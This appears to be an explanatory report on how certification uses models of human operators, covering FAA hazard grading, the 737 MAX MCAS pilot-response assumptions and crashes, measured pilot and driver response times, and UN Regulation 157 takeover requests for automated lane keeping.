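# Modelling human operators in the verification and certification of human-AI systems

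## What is an operator model, and where does certification use one?

An operator model is an explicit description, used in a safety argument, of how a person will perceive, decide or act. The person may be a pilot, a driver or a technician in the control room of a nuclear power station. The description can be a single number, such as the seconds a driver needs to take back the steering wheel, or a computer program that simulates a pilot from take-off to landing. Manufacturers need such models because many aircraft, vehicles and control systems are safe only if their operators do the right thing at the right moment, and before a product enters service the manufacturer has to argue that they will.

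Certification is an authority's formal approval that a product meets its safety rules. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a manufacturer seeking to certify a new aircraft type in the United States must demonstrate by analysis, test or both that the design complies with every applicable regulation. Verification is the part of that work showing that a system, or a model of it, meets its stated requirements. Validation shows that a model or assumption matches the real world, which for an operator model means real operators.

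Suppose, for example, that a standard requires household smoke alarms to sound a tone of a minimum loudness. A laboratory verifies an alarm by measuring the tone and finding it loud enough, and an authority certifies the alarm by accepting that result and permitting its sale. The standard is based on the assumption that a tone this loud will wake a sleeper, which only a test on sleepers can validate.

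In 1999 Bruck ran such a test, described in the review *Alarm Tones, Voice Warnings, and Musical Treatments* (2020). Bruck sounded a 60-decibel alarm on two nights in the homes of 36 people, 22 of them children, without telling them when. Every adult woke both times, but 85 per cent of the children slept through at least one alarm. The sample was small, but *Optimizing smoke alarm signals* (2020) lists several other studies in which the common high-pitched tone failed to wake children reliably. In one experiment, an alarm using the mother's voice woke 96 per cent of the children. An alarm can therefore fully meet its requirement even when the requirement rests on an operator model that is accurate only for adults.

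Assumptions about the surroundings can also be wrong. After its staff measured how sound fades inside houses, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission concluded that one alarm may be enough for a small single-level home but may not alert people everywhere in a two-level one.

Engineers outside aviation make the same distinction between verification and validation. NASA's systems engineering handbook describes verification as proof that a product conforms to its requirements. For validation, NASA tells engineers to keep asking, "Are we building the right product for our users and other stakeholders?"

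### From a list of failures to a reliability requirement

Much of the operator model's use in aircraft certification is in the functional hazard assessment, which lists how each function can fail and grades how severe each failure would be. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives its guidance for large aeroplanes in *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

Analysts start with functions and consider parts later. One function is to show the pilot the aircraft's attitude (its pitch and bank). This function can fail in different ways. For example, the main display can go blank while a standby instrument still works, every attitude display can go blank, or a display can show the wrong attitude without warning. Analysts list these failures early in the design, using service experience and engineering judgement. They also consider combinations, since losing two functions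 together can be worse than losing either alone.

They then grade each failure by its effects on the aircraft, the crew and everyone else. The FAA uses five classes, each with a limit on how often the failure may occur.

| Class | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on the crew | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None | None | No limit |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or capability | Slightly more workload | About 10⁻³ or less |
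| Major | Significant loss | Significantly more workload, or discomfort | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss | Distress, or too much workload to perform tasks reliably | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Usually loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacitation | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

The crew column already contains a rough operator model, because grading a failure as "major" or "hazardous" on this scale requires some idea of how much extra workload a crew can handle. Workload is the demand a task places on a person relative to their available mental capacity.

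In a sample assessment for small aeroplanes published in 2011, for example, the FAA grades the loss of the main attitude display as major, because the crew will turn to the standby instrument and work a little harder. Loss of every attitude display is catastrophic for an aircraft approved to fly on instruments. So is a misleading display, because the crew would follow it without knowing that it was wrong. A blank main display and a misleading one may come from similar equipment faults, but the FAA grades them differently because the pilots can tell that the blank one has failed.

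The last step turns the grade into a requirement. The limit of one in a billion flight hours for a catastrophic failure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from aircraft systems, which gave a budget of one in ten million. It then assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic system failures and divided the budget equally among them:

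10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

For the smallest single-engine aeroplanes, the FAA did the same calculation with a fatal accident rate of 10⁻⁴ and ten catastrophic failures, and got 10⁻⁶. These figures are shares of a historical accident rate, and the FAA warns that meeting the number alone does not prove compliance.

If an event is graded catastrophic, there is also a rule that no single failure may cause it, however unlikely that failure is. Designers therefore add independent backups. If one fault can go undetected and has a one-in-a-thousand probability of being present, the second fault needed to cause the catastrophe may occur no more than about once in a million hours, since 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹. The grade also determines how much analysis the manufacturer must do and how rigorously it must develop the software. A lower grade reduces the cost of the design, analysis and software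 development.

### How an assumption about the pilot lowers a grade

When analysts grade a failure, the FAA lets them count "alleviating factors", including the crew's ability to recognise the failure and act on it. For example, electric trim adjusts the controls so that the pilot doesn't have to hold a steady force on them. In a trim runaway, the motor keeps driving when it should have stopped, which pushes the nose up or down. The FAA's 2011 list for small aeroplanes grades a runaway with no failure indication as hazardous or catastrophic, depending on the phase of flight and how far the trim can move. If a sound alerts the pilot that the trim is moving, the grade drops to major. The FAA explains that runaways are not a significant problem "if pilot takes quick corrective action".

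For the smallest class of aeroplane, reclassifying a failure from catastrophic to major raises its allowed probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, a factor of a hundred. On a large airliner, the same change raises the limit by a factor of ten thousand, and the ban on single failures no longer applies. The motor is no more reliable, so the looser requirement depends on the alert and on a prediction that the pilot will hear it, understand it and respond in time.

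Under the FAA's 2024 guidance, a manufacturer may take credit for crew action only if the action needs no exceptional skill or strength and does not endanger the crew's other safety tasks. Crew action may not substitute for sound design, and analysts must consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. The manufacturer must also check that the crew will recognise the alert. The FAA classes this check as verification, although a claim about how real pilots behave is a matter for validation.

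Once evaluators judge the alert recognisable and the workload tolerable, the analysis may treat the crew's action as done. The FAA does not consider it feasible to estimate the probability of crew error, and its 2011 guidance allows a success probability of one for any crew task that evaluators have found reasonable. Equipment such as a pump, by contrast, enters the calculation with a failure rate. There is a case for assuming that the crew succeeds, since an invented error rate for a rare emergency would make the result look more precise than it is. But the analysis then treats a task pilots almost always perform the same as one they often fumble, provided both have passed the review. The NTSB found that Boeing graded the unintended activation of a 737 MAX flight-control function, which later figured in two fatal crashes, as only "major" because it assumed pilots would respond in time.

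### Three kinds of operator model

"The pilot will hear the alert and stop the trim" is an operator model in plain English. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, call this kind of model descriptive, meaning that it conveys the character of a person's behaviour but produces no numbers. A descriptive model is quick to write, pilots and engineers can debate it together, and it can reveal a step that nobody had thought about. However, it cannot be used to estimate how many seconds the pilot will take or how often the response will fail.

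Computational models do produce numbers. One of the simplest is Fitts' law, which predicts how long a person takes to point at a target. If the target lies at distance D and has width W, then

time = a + b · log(D / W),

where a and b are constants that experimenters measure. Doubling the distance adds as much time as halving the width. Larger computational models are programs that imitate attention, memory and choice while a simulated flight unfolds. For the runaway trim, an analyst could run such a program thousands of times, varying what else the pilot is doing when the alert sounds, and obtain a spread of response times to set against the time available. Simulations can hold a great deal of detail. But each run covers a single scenario, and in most cases nobody can run them all, so a simulation can expose a problem without being able to show that none remains.

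A formal model describes the operator in mathematics or logic, for instance as a set of states with rules for moving between them. When this is combined with a formal model of the trim system, a computer can either find a sequence of events in which the trim runs on unchecked or prove that the model permits no such sequence. The proof covers every case in the model, including combinations no tester would think to try, but no cases outside it. If the modelled pilot always notices the alert, the proof holds only for pilots who always notice it. Formal models also tend to leave out detail that simulations include, because every added detail enlarges the search.

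None of the three can be validated without observing real operators, because a formal proof or a detailed simulation can rest on a false assumption about people.

### Why the person is the hardest part to model

A full safety argument needs models of the machine, its surroundings and the operator. Engineers can model the machine because they design it, and the surroundings from knowledge of the field, such as weather, terrain and traffic. Wang and Pinto judge the operator considerably harder to model than either, because the model has to include psychological, neurological and social influences that are hard to describe formally.

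Much of what matters about an operator is also hidden. An engineer can read the state of a flight computer from its memory, but researchers have to infer workload, trust, boredom and awareness of the situation from performance, questionnaires or bodily signs such as heart rate and pupil size. These measures can disagree. People often try harder as a task gets harder, so performance holds steady while the strain grows. Very low workload can harm performance too, because bored people stop paying attention. Workload has no agreed formal definition. Wang and Pinto note that some critics dismiss the whole family of concepts as "folk" models with little scientific basis, while defenders point to a large body of experiments. Engineers still use these concepts because they help to predict performance.

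These states differ from one person to the next and change within the same person. Research on vigilance began in the Second World War, when researchers asked why sonar operators missed weak signals towards the end of a watch. The machine also changes these states. In experiments on automation, people missed more of its failures when it was more reliable, apparently because they checked it less often. An engineer who improves a component may therefore weaken the human backup for it, and an operator model validated on the old machine may not hold for the new one.

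### From fixed automation to systems that decide

The trim motor, like most cockpit equipment, is automation in Wang and Pinto's sense. It performs a limited set of tasks in a limited set of conditions, and its engineers could write dedicated software for each case. An operator model for such a machine can be fairly simple. It has to cover whether the pilot knows what the machine is doing and whether the pilot will step in when it goes wrong.

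That approach stops working when there are too many goals and situations to program one by one. The machine then has to sense its surroundings and choose its actions. Wang and Pinto call this autonomy, and it is the role many designers now intend for AI. Regulators divide such systems into finer categories, but the operator model changes in the same way for all of them. The machine now has its own representation of the world, which may differ from the pilot's, and it may act on an estimate of what the pilot has noticed. A safety argument then has to cover the information the pilot and the machine each have, the machine's estimate of what the pilot knows, and the pilot's beliefs about what information the machine has. Wang and Pinto found far fewer operator models for autonomy than for ordinary automation.

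Suppose an AI copilot detects another aircraft ahead, judges that the pilot has seen it too, and leaves the avoiding turn to the pilot. The pilot has not seen it and takes the copilot's silence to mean that the way is clear. A hazard assessment can still list "failure to avoid traffic" and grade it as catastrophic. But no sensor or motor has broken, so component failure rates cannot be used to estimate how often this will happen. The frequency depends on how often the pilot and the copilot are wrong about each other, and an operator model in which the pilot only hears an alert and responds cannot represent these errors.

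## How do aircraft rules assume a pilot will respond to a failure?

US certification guidance allows a manufacturer to assume that a pilot will notice a failure within a few seconds and respond correctly. Boeing relied on that assumption for the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure listed faulty assumptions about pilot responses among the causes, along with design flaws and poor oversight by the FAA. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. If they are right, an aircraft could comply even when its safety case relied on an incorrect model of how pilots respond.

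### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the older 737 it is based on. While designing it, Boeing found that the new engines and their housings pushed the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing changed some of the aerodynamics and added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack rose too far, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the adjustable horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down.

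According to the NTSB, MCAS on the aircraft as first delivered operated only while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. A high reading from either of the two angle-of-attack sensors could trigger it to move the stabiliser and push the nose down. Once the reading fell, MCAS returned the stabiliser to its earlier position. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading was still high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. A sensor stuck at a high reading would therefore trigger MCAS repeatedly, whatever the aircraft's actual angle of attack.

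### Four assumptions and a "major" grade

In its functional hazard assessment, Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS moved the stabiliser when it shouldn't, as far as the software allowed. It graded this failure "major" in normal flight. Four of its assumptions about the crew were:

- The crew readily recognises the unwanted movement and can counter it by moving the controls in the usual direction, without a special procedure.
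- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot acts immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
- The crew follows the emergency steps that it has trained to perform from memory.

Boeing told the NTSB that it makes these assumptions about flight-control failures on all its models, and the NTSB found them consistent with FAA regulations and guidance. The third assumption comes almost directly from the FAA's flight test guide, where the FAA treats heavy control forces after a failure as brief because it assumes the pilot will trim them away at once.

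Boeing also reasoned that if the nose-down movement continued, the pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for it. They would hold the control column firmly, disconnect the autopilot and autothrottle, disconnect the trim motor with two cutout switches, and trim by hand. This reasoning suits a motor that runs without stopping, but with a bad sensor MCAS ran for about ten seconds, stopped, and started again after the pilots corrected the trim.

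The grade also affected the hardware. The rules don't allow a single fault to cause a catastrophic failure, so a catastrophic grade would have ruled out a design in which one bad sensor could trigger MCAS. In 2016 Boeing revised MCAS to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed. Pilots reassessed the hazards in a motion simulator, and Boeing kept the same grade.

### What the simulator tests left out

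Boeing put pilots in a simulator to check its assumptions. Engineers moved the simulated stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots had three clues: the trim wheel turned beside them, the control column grew heavier and the nose dropped.

Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to see how pilots responded to unwanted MCAS movement regardless of the cause, so its simulator tests did not include one. In the real aircraft, a false angle-of-attack reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. None of these warnings appeared in the tests or in the safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed. The simulator pilots therefore did not have to identify the problem among several alerts, some with their own checklists, as an airline crew would.

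The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also reports that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator session and judged the outcome catastrophic. This was one pilot in one session, but he knew far more about the aircraft than an airline pilot would.

### What three crews did

The same fault occurred on three flights, and the flight recorders captured how each crew responded. On two consecutive Lion Air flights of the same aircraft, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, the difference was 59 degrees. Each time, the stick shaker started at about take-off and the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine or ten seconds.

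The first Lion Air crew countered several of these movements with electric trim before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. The crew worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabiliser, and landed safely using manual trim.

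A different crew flew the aircraft next, as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots responded with nose-up trim each time but did not fully counter the last few movements. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

Nine days later the FAA ordered a change to the 737 MAX flight manual. The new text described the effects of a false sensor reading and told pilots to use the runaway stabiliser procedure and leave the switches at cutout. Four months later, on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the captain began to trim the nose up roughly 12 seconds after the first MCAS movement began and about three seconds after it ended, but he corrected only part of it. After a second movement the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. The aircraft was still out of trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. About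 half a minute before impact the recorder showed electric trim working again, which suggests that the switches were no longer at cutout. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more, and the crash killed 157 people.

Boeing was partly right, since all three crews did re-trim, but none of them treated the first movement as a runaway stabiliser, and no two crews responded in the same way. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots. The crew that landed safely showed that the procedure could work, but they found it only after several activations. The safety assessment had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem immediately.

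A 2005 experiment had already given evidence against the assumption about memorised steps. Au sat 16 airline pilots of the Boeing 737 in front of a poster of the cockpit and talked them through failures, including runaway trim (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023, *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning as Expected*). Au had told them the study was about designing alerts, so they had not revised the procedures beforehand. Even without the stress of flying, they had trouble identifying the failures and choosing the right procedure, and they left out steps, added some or did them in the wrong order. Chandra and colleagues also cite a count of memorised steps at 11 operators. One operator had ten steps for a runaway stabiliser on the previous generation of 737. In 2017 the FAA advised airlines to limit such lists to three steps.

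### Where the four seconds came from

The FAA's guidance also gives times for the pilot's recognition and reaction. Recognition is the time a pilot takes to realise that something is wrong, and reaction is the time from then until the pilot starts to correct it. For autopilots and similar systems, the FAA recommends allowing at least one second for recognition and one to three seconds for reaction. The three-second reaction time applies in climb, cruise and descent. One second is enough on approach and just after take-off, because the crew should be watching closely.

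The FAA wrote these figures for test pilots. A test pilot who triggers an autopilot fault knows which fault is coming and could correct it at once, so the FAA tells the pilot to wait. The delay lets the fault develop as it would if the pilot first had to notice it. A successful recovery after the wait shows that a pilot who acts correctly at that moment can still control the aircraft. The test doesn't measure when an airline pilot would act.

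In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a group of several aviation authorities examining the certification of the 737 MAX, found that manufacturers seemed to be treating the waiting time as a prediction that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations and their Impact on Human Factors* (General Aviation Manufacturers Association, 2023) sets out this finding and the evidence behind it. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second. The reviewers found no studies supporting the FAA's times. They also questioned a regulation on out-of-trim flight that uses a fixed three seconds of trim movement, even for automatic systems that depend on the pilot to notice a runaway.

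### How long pilots take

The joint review cited several FAA studies in which general aviation pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise a malfunction and respond. It also cited a NASA experiment by Casner and colleagues in which 18 working Boeing 747 pilots all responded correctly to emergencies presented as in their training. However, even for expected events, they took much longer to respond than the guidance allows.

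More measurements appear in two literature reviews for the FAA, by Chandra and colleagues and by Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), in *Human Factors Information and Processes*. *Test pilot and airline pilot differences in facing unexpected events* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of pilot in an Airbus A320 simulator.

| Pilots | Event | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
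| 25 general aviation pilots | Runaway pitch trim | 10.5 s on average to the first action, then 35.4 s to pull the circuit breaker | Chandra and colleagues |
| Several simulator studies of one aircraft | Alert that needs immediate action | 8 to 11 s | Cardosi and colleagues |
| Pilots in an early study of collision alerts | Instruction to climb or descend | 1 to 7 s | Cardosi and colleagues |
| Pilots in a later study, with 40 s of warning | Instruction to climb or descend | Under 2 s | Cardosi and colleagues |
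| 16 pilots from a French aerospace school | Automation levels the aircraft during a descent | 18 s on average for the 7 who understood why | Cardosi and colleagues |
| 16 test and airline pilots | Unreliable airspeed | 23.4 s for test pilots, 42.6 s for airline pilots | Zheng and colleagues |

A few seconds is realistic for some events, such as a collision alert, which tells the pilot which way to fly. The fastest group had also already been warned about the other aircraft. The studies behind the figure of 8 to 11 seconds suggest that other events take longer because pilots have to decide what to do. Pilots in those studies took two or three seconds to detect the alert, five or six to decide, and one or two to start acting. The FAA's two-part model has no separate allowance for deciding.

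The trim experiment is the most similar to the MAX accidents. Beringer and Harris ran it in 1997 in a simulator of a small propeller aircraft, with 25 pilots who had at least 300 hours of flying. All but one took longer than three seconds to do anything. Only three responded in the best way, by holding down the autopilot disconnect switch and then pulling the circuit breaker. These were not airline pilots, who train more often and fly in pairs, so the times do not transfer directly to an airliner.

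Zheng and colleagues' comparison is the most direct evidence against using test pilots in place of airline pilots. With unreliable airspeed, which the MAX crews also faced, the airline pilots took 19 seconds longer on average than the test pilots. The sample was small, and diagnosing a false airspeed is harder than stopping a moving trim wheel. But even the test pilots took almost six times the assumed four seconds.

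Surprise probably explains part of the delay. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a researcher named Gillen cited earlier work suggesting that a strong startle can impair thinking for up to 30 seconds. The delay also depends on how ambiguous the cues are. In 1979 Hopf-Weichel and colleagues divided military flight emergencies into predictable, partly predictable and unpredictable ones. In a predictable emergency the cues are clear and the pilot matches them to a rehearsed set of actions, so a short fixed response time is a reasonable assumption. On the MAX the cues were ambiguous and pointed to several procedures, so the crews had to work out what was wrong before they could use anything they had rehearsed.

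A pilot's first action can be fast but inadequate. Chandra and colleagues describe a 1986 study of ground-proximity warnings in which pilots responded within about five seconds but often pulled up too slowly and too gently to have cleared the terrain. An operator model that contains only a reaction time would count those responses as successes, along with each time the Lion Air crew trimmed the nose back up.

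Most of this evidence comes from simulators. Cardosi and colleagues say that simulator results should be treated as the best case, because real flights add fatigue, workload and other influences. Manufacturers have their own measurements but treat them as proprietary and rarely publish them.

Researchers can also use flight recorder data to study how pilots respond. McCollum, in *First-Time Measures of Pilot Performance Have Potential to Transform Aviation Safety*, describes a project at MITRE, which runs the FAA's federally funded research centre. The researchers searched five years of data from 30 million flights for stalls and for occasions when two aircraft came too close together, and narrowed them to 16,000 flight records. They used the recorded alerts and control movements to time each step of the recovery, check whether the crew had done the steps in order, and compare the time taken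 with the time available. The article gives no response times, so it neither supports nor refutes the four-second figure. Stalls and close encounters also have dedicated warnings and well-practised responses. A failure like the one on the MAX is much rarer and would be harder to find in such data.

### What has changed since the crashes

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It asked the FAA to make Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that a failure could produce, to require the same of other airliners' manufacturers, and to notify foreign regulators. It also asked for better methods for validating assumptions about pilots, and for rules requiring manufacturers to use them. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found the existing ways of assessing human error unsatisfactory in 2002. In its last two recommendations, the NTSB asked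 the FAA to develop standards for cockpit systems that tell pilots which problem to deal with first, and then to require such systems.

Methods have improved slowly. The FAA's 2024 guidance on safety assessment replaced a 1988 version, but manufacturers may still treat the crew's action as certain once evaluators have accepted it. According to Cardosi and colleagues, in February 2024 the FAA was still compiling data on pilot performance, and there was no valid way to predict reliably what pilots would do in service. They also listed the handling of multiple, changing faults as a research gap, which is relevant to the NTSB's request for better diagnostic systems.

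A special committee on certification also suggested that manufacturers give airlines the assumptions in their safety assessments and use the airlines' experience to validate them. For example, an airline that knew its pilots had ten seconds to stop a runaway could look for evidence that they needed longer. In its response, the FAA (2022) promised to evaluate its regulations, policy and industry standards on the human-machine interface.

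Congress went further in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Under section 119, a manufacturer seeking a new or amended certificate for an airliner must show that it has made realistic assumptions about pilot response times. It must base these assumptions on test data, analysis or another technical method, and take account of the scientific consensus. Section 115 also requires realistic response times in the safety assessment of significant changes to an existing design, such as those that produced the MAX.

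The requirement in section 119 has no fixed starting date. Congress told the FAA to begin an expert review of pilot-response assumptions within 30 days, report the results, and then issue any regulations it judged necessary. Although the provision has been in *Title 49* of the U.S. Code since 2020, its ban on certifying an aircraft without realistic response times begins only the day after those regulations are issued. AVweb's *Senate Committee Interviews Nolen On FAA Safety, Certification Reform* reports that Billy Nolen, then acting head of the FAA, told senators that the agency had met over 60 per cent of the Act's requirements. Some senators complained about slow progress on others. The 60 per cent figure covers the whole Act, so it doesn't show whether the response-time rule is in force.

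GAMA, which represents manufacturers, accepts much of the criticism. In its 2023 report, it says manufacturers have no guidance on validating the assumptions about people in a hazard assessment, and it recommends that industry develop a method. Engineers should test a crew's response to each system alone and together with other systems, including parts of the cockpit the new design leaves unchanged. Such a test would have exposed the Boeing simulator pilots to the stick shaker and the disagreeing instruments.

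GAMA argues that manufacturers may keep using standard pilot response times if they validate them for the failure in question, under realistic operating conditions and with an element of surprise. There is a good case for this, because measured times range from under two seconds to more than forty. No replacement figure would suit every failure either, and a standard figure at least lets engineers compare designs. But the argument depends on manufacturers being willing to abandon the figure if pilots turn out to be slower.

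GAMA has since published two of the methods it called for. In December 2024 it issued a procedure for predicting crew errors, judging their severity and validating the results, and a year later, advice on choosing pilots for tests. Neither is mandatory. GAMA's working group has listed four reports so far and says more work is under way, but the list does not include the method for demonstrating response times that it recommended in 2023.

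### Choosing pilots who represent the users

Any validation in a simulator depends on which pilots take part. In *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025), GAMA says that airline pilots are generally the closest match to the eventual users. It recommends including some with little more than the minimum hours for the aircraft and, where practical, others with more than 3,000 hours. Test pilots who helped to develop the design or plan the scenarios should not be subjects. Training before a test should not hint at the failure being tested, since pilots who have just practised a runaway stabiliser will be looking for one.

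The 2020 Act has already had some effect. Section 128 requires manufacturers to use airline pilots of varying experience, from US and foreign carriers, in operational evaluations. The FAA has issued a notice on using airline pilots in the evaluations through which it sets training requirements. The FAA staff whom Cardosi and colleagues interviewed welcomed the change.

Several of the same staff objected to including foreign pilots because the FAA does not control their training and cultural norms may make some of them reluctant to admit difficulty. That would make a poor result hard to interpret. Cardosi and colleagues agree that this variety would make reliable trends harder to see. Yet both MAX accidents involved airlines outside the United States, and Congress told the FAA to consider differences in training and competence worldwide. If manufacturers sell an aircraft to those airlines,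 the operator model has to describe the variation among their pilots. Testing more pilots would deal with the statistical problem better than excluding foreign ones.

Certification tests currently use small samples. GAMA recommends three to five crews, in line with European guidance, and more for novel or complex designs. If one crew in ten would fail to respond in time, the chance that five crews chosen at random would all succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Even if one crew in three would fail, all five would succeed about 13 per cent of the time. A test of this size can reveal a design that confuses most pilots, and watching the crews may show why. But five successes are weak evidence for a hazard grade that assumes almost every crew will respond correctly and in time.

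## How do road vehicle rules model a driver who must take over?

Road vehicle rules use two models of a driver. One describes the person in the driver's seat, who has to take back control when an automated car signals them to. The other describes an imaginary "competent and careful" driver, whom engineers use as a standard for the automated system. They simulate this driver in a dangerous situation, such as another car swerving into the lane. If the simulated driver avoids a crash, the automated system should avoid it too.

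The model of the person who must take over is easy to confuse with the model of the imaginary driver used to test the automated system, but assuming reactions that are too slow has opposite effects in each. If engineers assume that the person in the seat is slower than people really are, the car allows more time than necessary, which is usually harmless. Making the imaginary driver too slow means that more crashes count as unavoidable, so the automated system gets an easier test.

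Both models appear in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which authorities use to approve automated lane keeping systems. These systems steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without input from the driver, on roads that have a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. The original regulation limited them to 60 km/h, but the version that took effect in January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

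### From the takeover request to an automatic stop

The car must issue a takeover request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand", whenever it can't continue by itself. If it knows about the problem in advance, as with a motorway exit, it must ask early enough to stop before that point should the driver never respond. For roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, it must ask as soon as it detects them. The sequence is then as follows:

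1. The car gives a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both. It shuts off films and any other non-driving activity on its own screens. It keeps driving and may slow down, but normally it may not stop.
2. Within four seconds it must escalate the warning, which now has to include something the driver can feel.
3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It turns on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s².
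4. The driver can take over at any time during the stop. Afterwards the system switches off, and nobody can reactivate it until the engine has been restarted.

At 130 km/h a car covers about 36 metres per second, so after issuing a takeover request it travels 144 metres before the warning has to escalate and 361 metres before the automatic stop may begin. Braking to a standstill at 4 m/s² takes another 163 metres. A car that holds its speed for the full ten seconds therefore has to issue the request at least about 525 metres before a motorway exit.

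The car must stop in the least risky place it can reach. A system that operates above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes as it stops, for instance to reach the hard shoulder. A system limited to lower speeds may stop in its own lane.

This operator model is more cautious than the one in US aircraft guidance, where analysts may treat a pilot's response as certain. The road rules require the car to have a plan for a driver who does nothing, and to deal with an imminent collision itself by emergency braking or swerving.

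The exception is a severe failure, such as the loss of the main control unit or electrical power. The car may then begin stopping immediately, and the United Nations accepts that the car may no longer be able to meet the regulation's requirements. The car only has to "aim" at a safe transfer to the driver. The safety argument therefore depends most on the driver during these failures, even though the driver may get the least warning.

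### What the car checks about the driver

Before and during automated driving, the car must check that someone is there to take over. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, the car issues a takeover request. It must also detect at least two signs within the past 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. If it doesn't, it warns the driver and issues a takeover request after at most 15 seconds.

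Suppose a driver passes out immediately after giving these signs. The car may take 30 seconds to detect this, warn for 15 and then wait 10 more before it begins to stop. At 130 km/h, it would travel about two kilometres in those 55 seconds. Manufacturers may build a faster system. The car is still driving itself throughout, so the delay would be dangerous only if the car met something it could not handle during that time.

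When the driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a takeover request, the system makes a last check and may switch off only if it finds the driver attentive. It counts the driver as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, are looking at the mirrors, or have turned their head mainly towards the driving task. A driver can also end automated driving by steering firmly, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel.

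### How long drivers take

Researchers have measured takeover times mostly in simulators. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies. Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Drivers were faster when the situation was urgent and slower when they were holding a device or looking away from the road. Drivers who had already been through a takeover in the same experiment were also faster. This suggests that real drivers, who may go months without a request, will be slower than the drivers in these experiments.

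Many of those experiments put drivers in an emergency. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) instead asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over with no danger ahead. The median takeover time was 4.56 seconds when drivers had only been watching the road and 6.06 seconds when they had been doing another task. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

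An average reveals little about how many drivers will miss a ten-second limit, because that depends on the slowest ones. Takeover times tend to cluster at the fast end, with a long tail of slow responses, and a log-normal distribution is a common way to describe this shape. If m is the median and s the spread of the logarithms, then

share still not driving after t seconds = 1 − Φ(ln(t / m) / s),

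where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses an illustrative spread of 0.5.

| Situation | Median | Not driving after 4 s (144 m) | Not driving after 10 s (361 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical experiment in the pooled studies | 2.4 s | 15% | 0.2% |
| No urgency, driver watching the road | 4.56 s | 60% | 6% |
| No urgency, driver busy | 6.06 s | 80% | 16% |

The last figure means that about one busy driver in six would not yet have taken over when the car was first allowed to begin its stop. It depends on the assumed spread, and a spread of 0.4 would lower it to about 11 per cent. Some of these drivers would also hurry once the warning escalated. But the difference between 0.2 and 16 per cent comes almost entirely from the situation, so a manufacturer that measured takeover times only in emergencies could badly underestimate how often its cars will stop on a motorway.

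### A model of why the times vary

A distribution describes situations that someone has already tested. To predict a new one, researchers need a model of what makes a driver act. One family of models treats the decision as the accumulation of evidence. The driver gathers signs that something is wrong, and acts when the total reaches a threshold:

evidence gained per second = k · (what the driver sees − what the driver expects) + noise.

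The driver might see the car ahead growing larger in the windscreen, and it grows faster when the gap closes faster. The constant k is how strongly the driver responds to the mismatch. If the threshold is 1, the driver acts after two seconds when evidence builds at 0.5 per second, and after five seconds when it builds at 0.2 per second. The noise makes response times vary even in identical situations, and it produces a long tail of slow responses when the evidence is weak.

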